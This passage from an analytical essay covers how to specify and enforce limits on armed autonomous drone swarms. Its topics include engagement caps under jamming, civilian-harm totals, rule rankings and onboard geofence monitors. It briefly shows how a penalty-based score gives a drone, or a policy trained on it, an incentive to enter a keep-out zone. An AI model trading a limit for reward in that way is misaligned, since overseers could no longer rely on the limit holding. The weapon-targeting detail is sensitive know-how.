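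The evidence that back-translation helps people check specifications is weak. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants judged specifications no more accurately from back-translated English than from the formulas. Back-translation may still help people catch simpler mistakes, such as a wrong number or a reversed inequality, which the experiment did not test separately.

A second reader would help most if the two made independent mistakes. If each independently missed half of the faulty formulas, only a quarter would get past both. But both readers would tend to approve specifications, so the real figure would probably be higher. Greenman and colleagues began their research after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed.

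Siu and colleagues recommend giving a reader several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that "yes" is not the easy answer. They also suggest training readers to look for broken rules, as auditors do. They have not tested either idea. A planning staff could apply both by telling the second reader that the file contains at least one harmful flight that obeys every limit, and asking the reader to find it.

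## Limits that apply to the swarm as a whole

Even if a planner writes a collective limit correctly, the individual drones may be unable to tell whether the swarm is within it. The cap of six engagements applies to the combined attacks of all 24 drones, but each drone has a reliable record only of its own. The planner could instead give each drone a limit that it can check alone, but together those limits would not be equivalent to the one the commander wanted.

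### Why limits on each drone do not add up

If the planner replaces the cap of six engagements with a rule that each drone may engage once, every drone can check the rule without a radio, but the swarm's 24 drones can then make 24 engagements. Giving every drone the same allowance cannot produce a total of six, because the only smaller allowance is zero.

Civilian harm adds up in the same way. Suppose a commander forbids any strike with more than one expected civilian death, and software estimates 0.3 deaths for each of six strikes. Each strike passes, but the expected total is 1.8 deaths. If each strike independently has a 30% chance of killing one civilian and otherwise harms nobody, the chance that at least one civilian dies is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A limit of one expected death for the whole mission would stop the swarm after three strikes.

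Adding up estimates also adds up their errors. If the population tables miss families who recently fled into the area, all six estimates may be too low. If the true figure were 0.6 deaths per strike, the expected total would be 3.6 deaths. The first strike can also make the second more dangerous for civilians, because people run to help the injured.

If the software counts strikes by map square, the cap of two engagements per square kilometre can still allow more than two strikes close together. Four squares meet at each corner of the grid, so the swarm could make two strikes in each of three squares, all within a few metres of the same point. A planner can prevent this by refusing any strike that has two earlier ones within 1.42 km of its aim point. That distance is slightly more than the diagonal of a square kilometre, so no square of that size, anywhere on the map, could contain three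 strikes.

Some harms arise only from a combination of strikes. Suppose four roads lead out of a district, and the swarm destroys an armoured vehicle on each, blocking the road. All four strikes comply with every rule in the mission file. People can still leave after the first three, but the fourth traps them. It would be odd to blame only the fourth strike, since it would have trapped nobody without the other three.

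A planner could forbid blocking all four roads at once with the formula G[0, 60 min] (o₁ ∨ o₂ ∨ o₃ ∨ o₄), where oₖ means that road k is open. A drone at one road would need to know the state of the other three. It is simpler to choose one road before launch and make it a no-strike zone, because a drone can check that alone. This works only if someone thinks of the roads before launch.

### What the law counts as one attack

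Whether an attack is proportionate can depend on what counts as one attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary" and does not say when several strikes form one attack. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC accepts that a concerted attack in several places has to be considered as a whole. Several states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The statute of the International Criminal Court similarly refers to the "overall" military advantage.

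An air raid on one factory is easy to see as a single attack, even if many aircraft drop bombs. It is harder to say whether a swarm mission is one attack or several. The commander makes one decision to launch, which suggests a single attack, but software then chooses up to six vehicles to strike, perhaps kilometres and half an hour apart and from unrelated units, which suggests a separate attack on each vehicle.

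Judging the mission as a whole can be stricter or more lenient than judging each strike separately. Suppose five strikes on a column have an expected harm of 0.1 deaths each, and a sixth, on a parked vehicle of little importance, has an expected harm of 1.3, for a total of 1.8. The mission as a whole might pass because stopping the column is so valuable, although the sixth strike would fail on its own. If all six strikes instead have an expected harm of 0.3, each might pass separately without anyone checking the total.

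Several strikes together can also have more military value than the same strikes would have individually. A column that might drive on after losing one vehicle may stop after losing six. A commander who assesses each strike separately could therefore underestimate the advantage as well as the harm.

A planner can limit the harm without settling this dispute. The file can set one ceiling on harm for each strike and another for the whole mission, and the swarm must satisfy both. A commander still has to judge the military advantage, which neither ceiling measures.

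### Logics that count drones

The formulas for the example mission used n for the number of engagements but did not specify how a drone would obtain it. Some logics define counts within the formula. Counting LTL can require a minimum number of robots to satisfy a condition, and census STL, as Paul and colleagues describe it, counts agents within a population. *STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also discusses a logic for smart cities with an operator that combines a measured quantity across places. Such an operator would suit a limit on total expected harm.

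The basic condition in Swarm-STL, from Cheng and colleagues, is true when at least N drones satisfy a requirement at the same moment, whichever drones they are:

number of drones i with h(xᵢ) ≥ 0 is at least N

Here xᵢ is the state of drone i, such as its position and speed, and h measures how well that state meets the requirement. A planner can negate this minimum to set a maximum. For example, "at most two drones in this square" means "not at least three".

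A limit on total engagements needs a count over time, because if three drones strike in the same square at minutes 5, 15 and 25, no more than one is attacking at any moment. The planner could give each drone a record s that becomes true when it commits to an attack and stays true afterwards. "At most six engagements" would then be written as "not (at least seven drones with s true)". This works for one-way drones, but a drone that dropped four munitions would count only once. Cheng and colleagues' planner would also need changes, because it accepts only conditions that are linear in a drone's position.

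Cheng and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation. In the larger test, four groups of 20, 5, 15 and 30 robots had to reach four places that required 20, 5, 25 and 10 robots. The planner assigned the groups to places by treating each group as a unit, which can make a limit stricter than intended. Under a limit of "at most two drones in this square", it would allow a group of two to enter but not two lone drones from different groups.

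STL-GO counts a drone's neighbours. It represents the swarm as several graphs, in which a line between two drones may mean that they can communicate, that one can sense the other or that they are a certain distance apart. A formula can require the number of neighbours that satisfy a condition to lie between a minimum and a maximum. For one-way drones, whose last position is also the place of their strike, the density rule becomes:

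G[0, 60 min] (e → In_D[0, 1] s)

D links drones less than 1.42 km apart, and e means this drone is attacking. The formula means that whenever a drone attacks, at most one of its neighbours in D has already committed to an attack.

Zhao and colleagues also give each drone its own monitor, which outputs "true", "false" or "undetermined". The monitor can determine whether a formula is true if it has the states of all the relevant neighbours, or if there are too few neighbours to reach a required minimum. Otherwise the result may be "undetermined". A similar calculation would help with the cap of six. If a drone has records of three engagements and has lost contact with two drones that can each attack once, the total is between three and five, so one more engagement stays within the cap. If it has lost contact with five such drones, the total could already be eight, and the software should block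 another engagement.

This monitor analyses recorded data and assumes that each drone knows which drones are linked. Jamming undermines that assumption because a silent drone may be out of range, jammed or destroyed. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a bike-sharing system and a group of drones. Paul and colleagues extended it to planning and tested it with up to 12 simulated drones, nine to locate emergencies and three to carry out rescues. That mission set only minimum counts, such as at least one drone within communication range. The software also accepts maximums, but the search-and-rescue tests did not show how it would handle a cap on strikes.

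A planner might also want to specify when a count can be trusted. In *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata*, Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues (2025) use a logic called STREL, which describes routes through a changing network. In simulated flocks, they checked whether drones stayed in contact with the rest and reconnected promptly after losing it. Their software can check this during a flight as well as afterwards. Because STREL can measure a route by its number of links, a planner could allow a drone to attack only if a message can reach the drone keeping the count in at most three hops.

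### Keeping count when drones lose contact

Drones that lose contact with each other can together exceed a limit set for the whole swarm. Suppose the limit is six engagements and jamming splits the swarm in half before the first one. Software in each half still shows six engagements remaining, so the swarm can make 12. This problem is known in computer science as the CAP theorem. When a network splits, its parts cannot all keep changing a shared number and also keep every copy the same. Someone therefore has to decide before launch whether drones that lose contact may exceed the limit or must give up some attacks.

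The table shows the maximum number of engagements the swarm could make under each of five schemes if each drone can attack once and contact fails before the first engagement.

| How the swarm keeps count | All 24 in contact | Two halves of 12 | All 24 isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone keeps the count and approves every attack | 6 | 6, all by the half with that drone | 1 |
| Every drone keeps a copy of the count | 6 | 12 | 24 |
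| Every drone keeps a copy, and 13 drones must agree to an attack | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Each planned half has a quota of three | 6 | 6, three by each half | 24 |
| Six drones each hold one permission | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Having one drone keep the count is the simplest method, but if that drone crashes, all attacks stop. Letting the others elect a replacement brings back the original problem, because if the swarm splits, each half could have its own count-keeper and approve six attacks.

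Shared copies work as long as messages arrive before any drone acts on an outdated count. Two drones can commit at the same moment even in good contact, though the second row of the table assumes they do not. Requiring 13 of the 24 drones to agree prevents this and stops two separated groups from both attacking. Any two groups of 13 share at least two drones, so if 13 drones record each engagement, any later group of 13 includes some with the right count. But once the swarm has lost 12 drones, it can no longer attack, even if the other 12 are in perfect contact.

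Quotas of three keep the total at six only if the swarm divides where the planner expected. If each planned half splits in two, each part may use the full quota of three, and the swarm can make 12 engagements again. Quotas can also leave permitted engagements unused. Suppose the area contains six armoured vehicles, each equally likely to be on either side, and each half of the swarm searches one side. Even if the drones found every vehicle, the quotas would allow them to engage about 5.1 on average, and all six only 31% of the time.

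When individual drones hold the permissions to engage, the swarm stays within its engagement limit however the network breaks. The planner can also use these permissions to enforce the density rule. If the search area is divided into six blocks of 2 km by 2 km and each permission is valid only in its own block, no square of a map grid aligned with the blocks can contain more than one engagement. Each drone can then check both collective limits on its own. However, tying permissions to blocks can reduce the number of possible engagements, since six vehicles scattered at random would allow only about four on average. A permission is also lost if the drone holding it crashes.

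Drones in contact could pass unused permissions to one another, but the sender has to delete its permission before sending it. If the message gets lost, the swarm loses one engagement. If the sender waits for an acknowledgement before deleting, a lost acknowledgement leaves two copies of the permission, and the swarm could make one more engagement than its limit allows.

The software also needs a rule for attacks with an unknown outcome. If a drone commits to an attack and then stops transmitting, it may have struck or crashed on the way. Counting the engagement when the drone commits avoids an undercount. When separated groups meet again, their records have to identify each engagement. If two groups have each made two engagements, the total is four, but software that kept only the larger count would show two.

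### Who decides when drones pool their readings

Drones can also combine what they see before one of them attacks. The rule for doing so affects how many mistakes they make. In the invented example from the section on conditions, a classifier found 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flagged 2% of civilian ones in an area with 10 armoured and 490 civilian vehicles. If three drones look at every vehicle and their errors are independent, the expected results are:

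| Rule for three drones | Armoured vehicles flagged, of 10 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 490 |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 8.6 | 0.004 |
| Two of the three must agree | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| One leader decides | 9.5 | 9.8 |

If the drones' errors are identical instead, as they may be with the same software, every rule produces the leader's result.

The choice of rule also affects who can be held responsible for a strike. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article by Burak Oktenli for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes three arrangements that he sees in Ukraine. Some small teams engage only when every member's threshold is met. Oktenli considers responsibility easy to trace in these teams because the human confirmations are explicit and recorded. Larger operations need only some of the drones to reach their targets, so responsibility spreads across the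 whole group. In the third arrangement, a lead drone coordinates and the rest follow. Responsibility then falls mainly on whoever set the lead drone's parameters, and an enemy who misleads that drone also misleads the others.

The first of these judgements depends more on the humans than on the rule. If software on three drones must agree and no person confirms anything, requiring unanimity reduces errors but does not record a human decision. Accounts of Operation Spiderweb, for example, differ on who made the decisions. Oktenli writes that one pilot reportedly flew each drone, which would give every strike its own decision-maker. According to RUSI, the drones had preprogrammed targets, which suggests that the people who planned the raid made the decisions.

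In a swarm without human confirmation, the last human decision may be the choice of area. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an opinion article by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz about ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut. He quotes a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, whoever selected the area made a single decision for all ten drones and everyone in the area.

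Oktenli expects good records to help investigators. A log can show when sensors agreed, what probability the software gave an identification, and whether its answer changed back and forth, but not whether the sensors were right. An enemy who slowly distorts the swarm's shared picture over several weeks could leave logs that look orderly, so Oktenli also wants militaries to check the integrity of the incoming data. He does not discuss a difficulty with one-way drones, which destroy their own logs when they strike. If jamming has cut the link, investigators may have no record of why a drone attacked.

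He also wants the combining rule to be part of the weapons review that Article 36 of the Additional Protocol requires before a state uses a new weapon. Reviewers should be able to say where human judgement enters in each mode of operation, and for a swarm, lost contact has to count as a mode. If two of three drones must agree and one loses contact with the others, its software can either refuse to attack or rely on that drone's own reading. Relying on its own reading moves the swarm from the second row of the table to the third, and the number of civilian vehicles flagged rises from 0.6 to 9.8.

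## When the mission goal and a limit conflict

A swarm limited to six engagements will sometimes have to leave a seventh armoured vehicle alone. The commander settled that conflict in advance by setting the limit. Conflicts are harder to resolve when no plan satisfies every rule. The software then needs either a way to choose which rule to relax or an instruction to stop.

### How conflicts arise

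If a drone is ordered to photograph a hospital roof from directly above, and a keep-out geofence surrounds the hospital, no flight can satisfy both. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, call such a specification unsatisfiable, because the robot fails whatever its surroundings do. They call a specification unrealizable if the surroundings can prevent the robot from fulfilling it. In their example, a robot must travel along a hallway to a goal with its camera on, but must not enter one room on the way while it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can move around the first four rooms forever without breaking a rule, but it never reaches the goal. Their software looks for a minimal set of conflicting rules, which here leaves out the camera rule, so whoever wrote the specification knows which rules to reconsider.

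Almost every real mission is unrealizable in this sense, since a strong enough headwind can stop any drone from getting home. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that nobody can guarantee all safety rules under all conditions. A commander therefore has to decide what the swarm should do when conditions keep it from meeting every requirement.

New information during a flight can also make a limit impossible to keep. If headquarters sends a new keep-out zone to a drone already 200 m inside it, the drone needs eight seconds to leave at 25 m/s, and it breaks the limit until then, whatever route it takes.

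Two limits can also conflict with each other. Suppose a drone has enough battery to fly 4.5 km. The straight route home is 4 km long and crosses a keep-out zone, and the way round is 5 km. The drone can enter the zone or run out of battery, and either one breaks a rule. A planner can prevent this by calculating the battery reserve along permitted routes instead of in a straight line, although a zone that appears after launch can still make that reserve too small.

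Widely used autopilots handle conflicts between missions and limits badly. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for logic errors in the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot, and confirmed 105 in simulation. PX4 checks a mission against the geofence when an operator uploads the mission. If the operator later adds a no-fly zone across the route, PX4 accepts the zone but does not reliably recheck the mission, so the drone can fly into the zone.

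Limits on force are easier to reconcile than limits on position. A drone that never attacks obeys the no-strike zone, the target rule and both caps, so these limits can conflict only with a goal or with a duty such as protecting soldiers, never with one another. Limits on position can conflict with one another because every position a drone in the air can reach may break at least one of them.

### Hard limits and penalties

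If a limit is a hard constraint, the planning software discards every plan that breaks it, which may leave none to carry out. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) reports that this often triggers a cautious fallback that "freezes" the robot. A car can freeze by stopping, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

With a soft constraint, the software may break the limit but pays a penalty for doing so. Suppose it earns 3 points for each target found and loses 10 for each entry into a keep-out zone:

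score = 3 × targets found − 10 × zone entries

A mission score might give 3 points per target and subtract 10 for entering the zone. If the zone holds four targets, staying out scores 0 and entering scores 12 − 10 = 2, so the software sends a drone in. With three targets, entering would score −1 and the drone would stay out. The penalty therefore keeps drones out only when the zone holds fewer than four targets. A policy trained on this score would have the same incentive to enter.

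The software also scores every detection as an armoured vehicle, although about half the detections from the classifier in the earlier example were civilian vehicles. Four detections in the zone would then represent about two armoured vehicles, worth 6 points, but the software would count 12 points and the drone would enter. A penalty per entry does not increase with time spent in the zone, so a drone that has entered can stay without further penalty, and a drone that was inside when the zone appeared incurs no penalty for staying.

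Raising the penalty helps only if the planner knows how much the swarm could gain. If the area holds ten targets, the swarm can earn at most 30 points, and a penalty of 31 will keep it out. If 40 more targets arrive, the same penalty is too small. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars, warns that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

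Weights can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose one route spends ten seconds in the zone and gets home on time, another avoids the zone and gets home ten minutes late, and a third spends six seconds in the zone and gets home six minutes late. With penalties of w₁ per second in the zone and w₂ per minute late, the first two routes have total penalties of 10w₁ and 10w₂, which average 5(w₁ + w₂). The third has a total of 6(w₁ + w₂), so at least one of the others always has a lower penalty. The software will therefore never pick the third route, whatever the weights, even if the commander would prefer it.

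*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013), an early paper on conflicting missions, describes priorities but uses a weighted scheme. Each formula has a reward, and the planner searches for the plan with the highest total. Three minor rules worth 4 points each therefore outweigh one important rule worth 10.

### Strict order and least violation

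With a strict priority order, which mathematicians call lexicographic, the planner compares two plans on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. If the keep-out zone ranks above finding targets, a plan that stays out of the zone beats any plan that enters it, however many targets the zone holds. This means nobody has to decide how many points a target is worth.

If every plan breaks some rule, the software also has to measure how badly each plan breaks it. Minimum-violation planning picks the plan that breaks the least important rules by the least amount. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) gives each route a "level of unsafety" for this purpose. For the drone caught 200 m inside a new zone, a yes-or-no score would rate all routes the same, since they all break the rule. If the software instead counts the seconds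 spent inside, it will choose the quickest way out.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a wider framework built on this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores an outcome 0 if it complies and higher the worse the violation. A rulebook ranks the rules, but it may leave some at equal rank and others unranked against each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less. The framework does not classify any task as impossible, so if all outcomes are terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

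*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) explains that a weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook in which all rules share the same rank, while a strict order corresponds to one in which every rule has its own rank. Leaving two rules unranked relative to each other lets the software choose freely between some plans. That is fine when the choice is between returning late and missing a strip of the search, but not when it affects anything the commander cares about.

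Under a strict ranking of rules, a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs a large difference on a lower one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats a plan with 3.006 and 2, because the higher rule decides. If the figures were metres inside a fence and seconds late, the drone would arrive 98 seconds later to intrude one millimetre less. To avoid this, Halder and colleagues group violations into bands and compare the bands. Full compliance has its own band, so a small violation is never treated as compliance.

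Bands also make the calculation easier. If lateness has four bands, numbered 0 to 3, the software can minimise 4 × (fence band) + (lateness band). A fence violation one band worse then outweighs any amount of lateness, so the fence rule takes strict priority. This works only because the bands cap the lateness score at 3. The disadvantage is that the software may choose a slightly worse fence violation within the same band to save time.

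Uncertainty makes a strict ranking of rules harder to use, because the risk of breaking the top rule is rarely zero. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk. If it keeps its speed, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross. Braking hard or moving a metre out of its lane removes the risk. If avoiding collisions ranks first and lane-keeping second, a strict ranking with no tolerance for risk would make the car brake hard for every such group. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a threshold below which the software ignores the risk. Depending on the thresholds and the measure of risk, each of the four actions can come out best under the same ranking.

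The chance that a munition strays into a no-strike zone is never exactly zero, so ranking the zone strictly above the mission goal, with no threshold for acceptable risk, would forbid every attack. The commander has to accept some probability of a stray munition, and that number may matter more than the ranking.

Minimum-violation planning suits limits on flight better than limits on force. It looks for the least bad option, which makes sense for a vehicle that has to do something, such as a car in traffic. A weapon can nearly always hold its fire, so nothing justifies letting software look for the least bad strike inside a no-strike zone. A planner should therefore keep limits on force as hard constraints and rank only the limits on flight.

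### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers. In one of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car, and a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Neither ranking is an engineering error. For a swarm, the equivalent choices belong to the commander and the commander's legal adviser, and a manufacturer's default ranking would make those choices for them without anyone noticing.

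Nobody can list every conflict in advance. Ten rules can clash in 45 pairs and in more than 1,000 combinations of two or more. The main advantage of ranking the rules is that it settles every conflict, including those nobody thought of, but it may do so in a way the commander would have rejected. If the keep-out zone ranks above the battery reserve, a drone may fly the long way round, run out of power and fall on a housing estate. Planning staff can look for such cases by simulating clashes between pairs of rules and showing the results to the commander.

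Adding a rule late is also risky. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is sure to preserve the existing order only if it goes at the bottom. If headquarters adds a rule there to protect a clinic, that rule would rank below everything else, including the search. It is better to add the clinic to the list of sites that an existing high-ranked rule protects.

A commander can also say which limits may be relaxed and how. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) describes software that applies the user's preferred relaxations if the task proves impossible. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) distinguishes relaxing a rule in space, in time or by dropping part of it. In the example mission, these might mean passing 450 m from the hospital instead of 500 m, landing at minute 62 instead of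 60, or leaving a strip unsearched. The paper warns that even briefly switching off a rule that has to hold continuously may be undesirable. A commander might allow the late landing and the unsearched strip but not the smaller distance.

### When no permitted plan exists

If the software finds no permitted plan, the default is not to attack. Choosing a default flight action is harder because every option can fail.

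| Default | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Battery and a permitted route | The route or the base may lie inside a new zone |
| Hold or circle | Battery and clear airspace | The battery runs down and the conflict remains |
| Land at once | Clear ground below | People may be nearby, or may find the weapon later |
| Ask an operator | A working link and a free operator | The answer may come too late or not at all |

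Liang and colleagues also found faults in the first of these defaults. An autopilot could head for a return point inside a restricted zone, and a drone caught between two zones could move back and forth between them.

The best default depends on how much battery is left. *DesCert* (2022), a project on certifying software, uses separate battery thresholds for returning home and for landing. In a battery emergency, its example drone lands at once instead of trying to fly home.

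Asking an operator works best with a few drones and a good link. In Halder and colleagues' design, a human safety operator or an automated checker should approve any plan that breaks a rule on purpose. If neither approves, the vehicle performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. But a new zone could affect all 24 drones at once, and at 30 seconds per question the last drone would wait 12 minutes for an answer. The software therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats silence as refusal.

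Aborting can harm people too. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019), which deals with unarmed aircraft, notes that even the lightest falling drone can injure someone on the ground. An armed drone also brings its explosive down with it. Many one-way attack drones cannot land undamaged, so after an abort they stay in the air with their warheads while their batteries run down. A device that cuts the engine ends the flight, but the danger to people still depends on where the drone falls.

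A planner can reduce this risk by choosing landing sites away from homes and roads before launch. A site in the middle of the search area is at most 3.6 km from any corner, or about two and a half minutes at 25 m/s. Each drone would have to reserve enough battery for that flight, plus an allowance for wind and detours, which would slightly shorten its search.

### Whether rigid limits endanger friendly forces

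A commander may object that hard limits can get soldiers killed. Suppose an armoured vehicle 540 m from the hospital is firing on a friendly platoon. The swarm overhead could stop it but will not, because its aim points must be at least 550 m from the hospital. Under the US standing rules of engagement, commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units. The commander may therefore argue that software should be able to break a limit when friendly lives depend on it.

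The main reply is that the limit binds only the swarm, so the commander can still use another weapon with a person choosing the target. An exception for "friendly troops in danger" would also depend on a judgement that software cannot make reliably, for the same reasons that it cannot recognise hostile intent. Each mistake would weaken the protection around the hospital.

This reply is weaker if the swarm is the only weapon in range and jamming has cut the commander's link to it. A planner can partly answer the objection by adding an exception that software can check. For example, an authenticated request from the platoon could reduce the hospital margin from 500 m to 300 m for five minutes, or the swarm could reserve two of its six engagements for such requests. A person then decides that the danger is real, and the log records who made that decision. Jamming could block this request too,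 although a short-range signal from troops directly below is more likely to get through.

The objection is also stronger against some limits than others. The commander chose the cap of six and most of the 500 m margin, and can relax them in advance for emergencies. The law protects the hospital itself, and danger to nearby troops does not by itself remove that protection.

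## Enforcing a geofence in flight

A hard limit in planning software holds only while the software and the aircraft work as intended. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues use the incident in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* to argue for a second onboard system that does not depend on the first. The second system must detect that the drone is heading for the boundary while there is still room to stop.

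### A simple system that watches a complex one

Runtime assurance has four parts. An untrusted controller, such as a commercial autopilot or a neural network, flies the mission. A monitor checks the drone's state many times a second. A recovery controller performs one safe action, such as braking. A switching rule determines when the recovery controller takes over. Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and two colleagues described in 1998 as a way to use off-the-shelf components in systems that must not fail.

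The monitor has to switch to the recovery controller before the drone reaches the fence. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains all acceptable states, from the recovery region, the smaller part of the safe region from which the recovery controller can always keep the drone safe. The monitor has to switch before the drone leaves the recovery region. Whether the drone is still in that region depends on its speed as well as its position. A drone 50 m from a fence may have plenty of room to brake at 10 m/s and too little at 25 m/s.

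Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller, which are much simpler than the autopilot. But these parts have to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the recovery controller and leaves the aircraft unprotected. Dill and colleagues find this weakness in most commercial drones, whose geofence shares its sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot and so fails when the autopilot does.

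Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the recovery controller before flight. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some verify it thoroughly, while others have the computer calculate recovery manoeuvres during the flight and store the latest one that passed a safety check, so that the drone can carry it out at any time. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that such checks can replace verification of the recovery controller. In their case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, the checks prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

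The standards body ASTM publishes a civil aviation standard for this design, F3269. The 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, covered only uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems generally. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show that they built and checked the software to aviation standards from the start.

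According to its 2017 edition, the standard is meant to help an applicant give evidence to a civil aviation authority, which then decides whether to grant approval. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues' paper on the thinking behind the revision has co-authors from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing, but their participation does not amount to acceptance by the regulator. Civil approval would not be enough for a military swarm, because the standard covers how an aircraft behaves and sets no rule for where a weapon may land.

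### How much room a drone needs

The monitor has to act early enough to cover the delay before the drone responds, the manoeuvre itself and any error in the drone's estimated position. For a drone that brakes in a straight line:

margin = v × t + v² / (2a) + position error

A drone's stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes and a the braking rate. At 25 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², the drone covers 12.5 m before it reacts and 62.5 m while it brakes, or 75 m in total. At half the speed it needs about 22 m, because the braking distance falls to a quarter.

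A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away from the fence. Its turn radius is v² / (g × tan φ), where v is its speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 25 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the radius is about 110 m. A drone that approaches a straight fence head-on gets that much closer to the fence while turning parallel to it.

A drone can need even more room if its motors are cut. Without air resistance, a multirotor would fall 100 m in about 4.5 seconds while travelling 113 m forward. The table adds an invented position error of 20 m to each case.

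| How a drone at 25 m/s stays inside the fence | Delay | Manoeuvre | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor brakes at 5 m/s² | 12.5 m | 62.5 m | 20 m | 95 m |
| Fixed-wing drone turns at a 30-degree bank | 12.5 m | 110 m | 20 m | 143 m |
| Multirotor cuts its motors at a height of 100 m | 12.5 m | 113 m | 20 m | 145 m |

These figures assume still air. A 5 m/s wind blowing towards the fence adds about 39 m for the fixed-wing drone, because it drifts during the turn and has to turn further before it stops getting closer. The third row does not apply to fixed-wing drones, which may glide for hundreds of metres without power. They need a parachute or a control surface that forces them down.

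The margin reduces the area the swarm can fly in. If the edge of the 6 km by 4 km search area is also the keep-in fence, a margin of 143 m on every side leaves about 21.2 of the 24 square kilometres, a loss of 12%. A planner can avoid this loss by moving the fence outward, if nothing in the added strip needs protection. Narrow gaps between fences are harder to deal with. Even in still air and with a perfect position estimate, a fixed-wing drone that needs 220 m to reverse course cannot turn back between two fences 200 m apart.

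### Safeguard

NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard as a monitor in a separate unit, with its own position sensors, that can go on almost any small or midsize drone. Before the flight, an operator loads one stay-in region and any number of stay-out regions as polygons with height limits. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, describe three boundaries for each region:

- The hard boundary is the limit itself.
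- The terminate boundary is at a distance ε from the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after losing power.
- The warning boundary is farther away still, at ε multiplied by a factor greater than one that the operator chooses.

Safeguard recalculates ε throughout the flight, so the buffers grow when the drone speeds up. When the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone away. When the drone crosses the terminate boundary, Safeguard signals a separate mechanism that can cut power to the motors, open a parachute or force a landing.

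NASA also tried to verify the system's geometric calculations. One of Safeguard's two methods for deciding whether a point is inside a polygon draws a line outwards from the point and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside. Dill and colleagues report that they proved many of the core functions correct with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, but the proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, whereas computers round. The team therefore compared the program with its specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each, and checked that the two disagreed only at points very close to an edge.

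In the first flight tests that Young and colleagues describe, a drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangle while Safeguard recorded its signals without acting on them. There were no false alarms or missed detections. In a second test, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a closed intersection. The warning made it stop and back away. It then tried its flight plan again and was turned back twice more. This kept the drone within its limit, but repeated attempts could drain its battery. The researchers also simulated an autopilot that ignored every command, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone.

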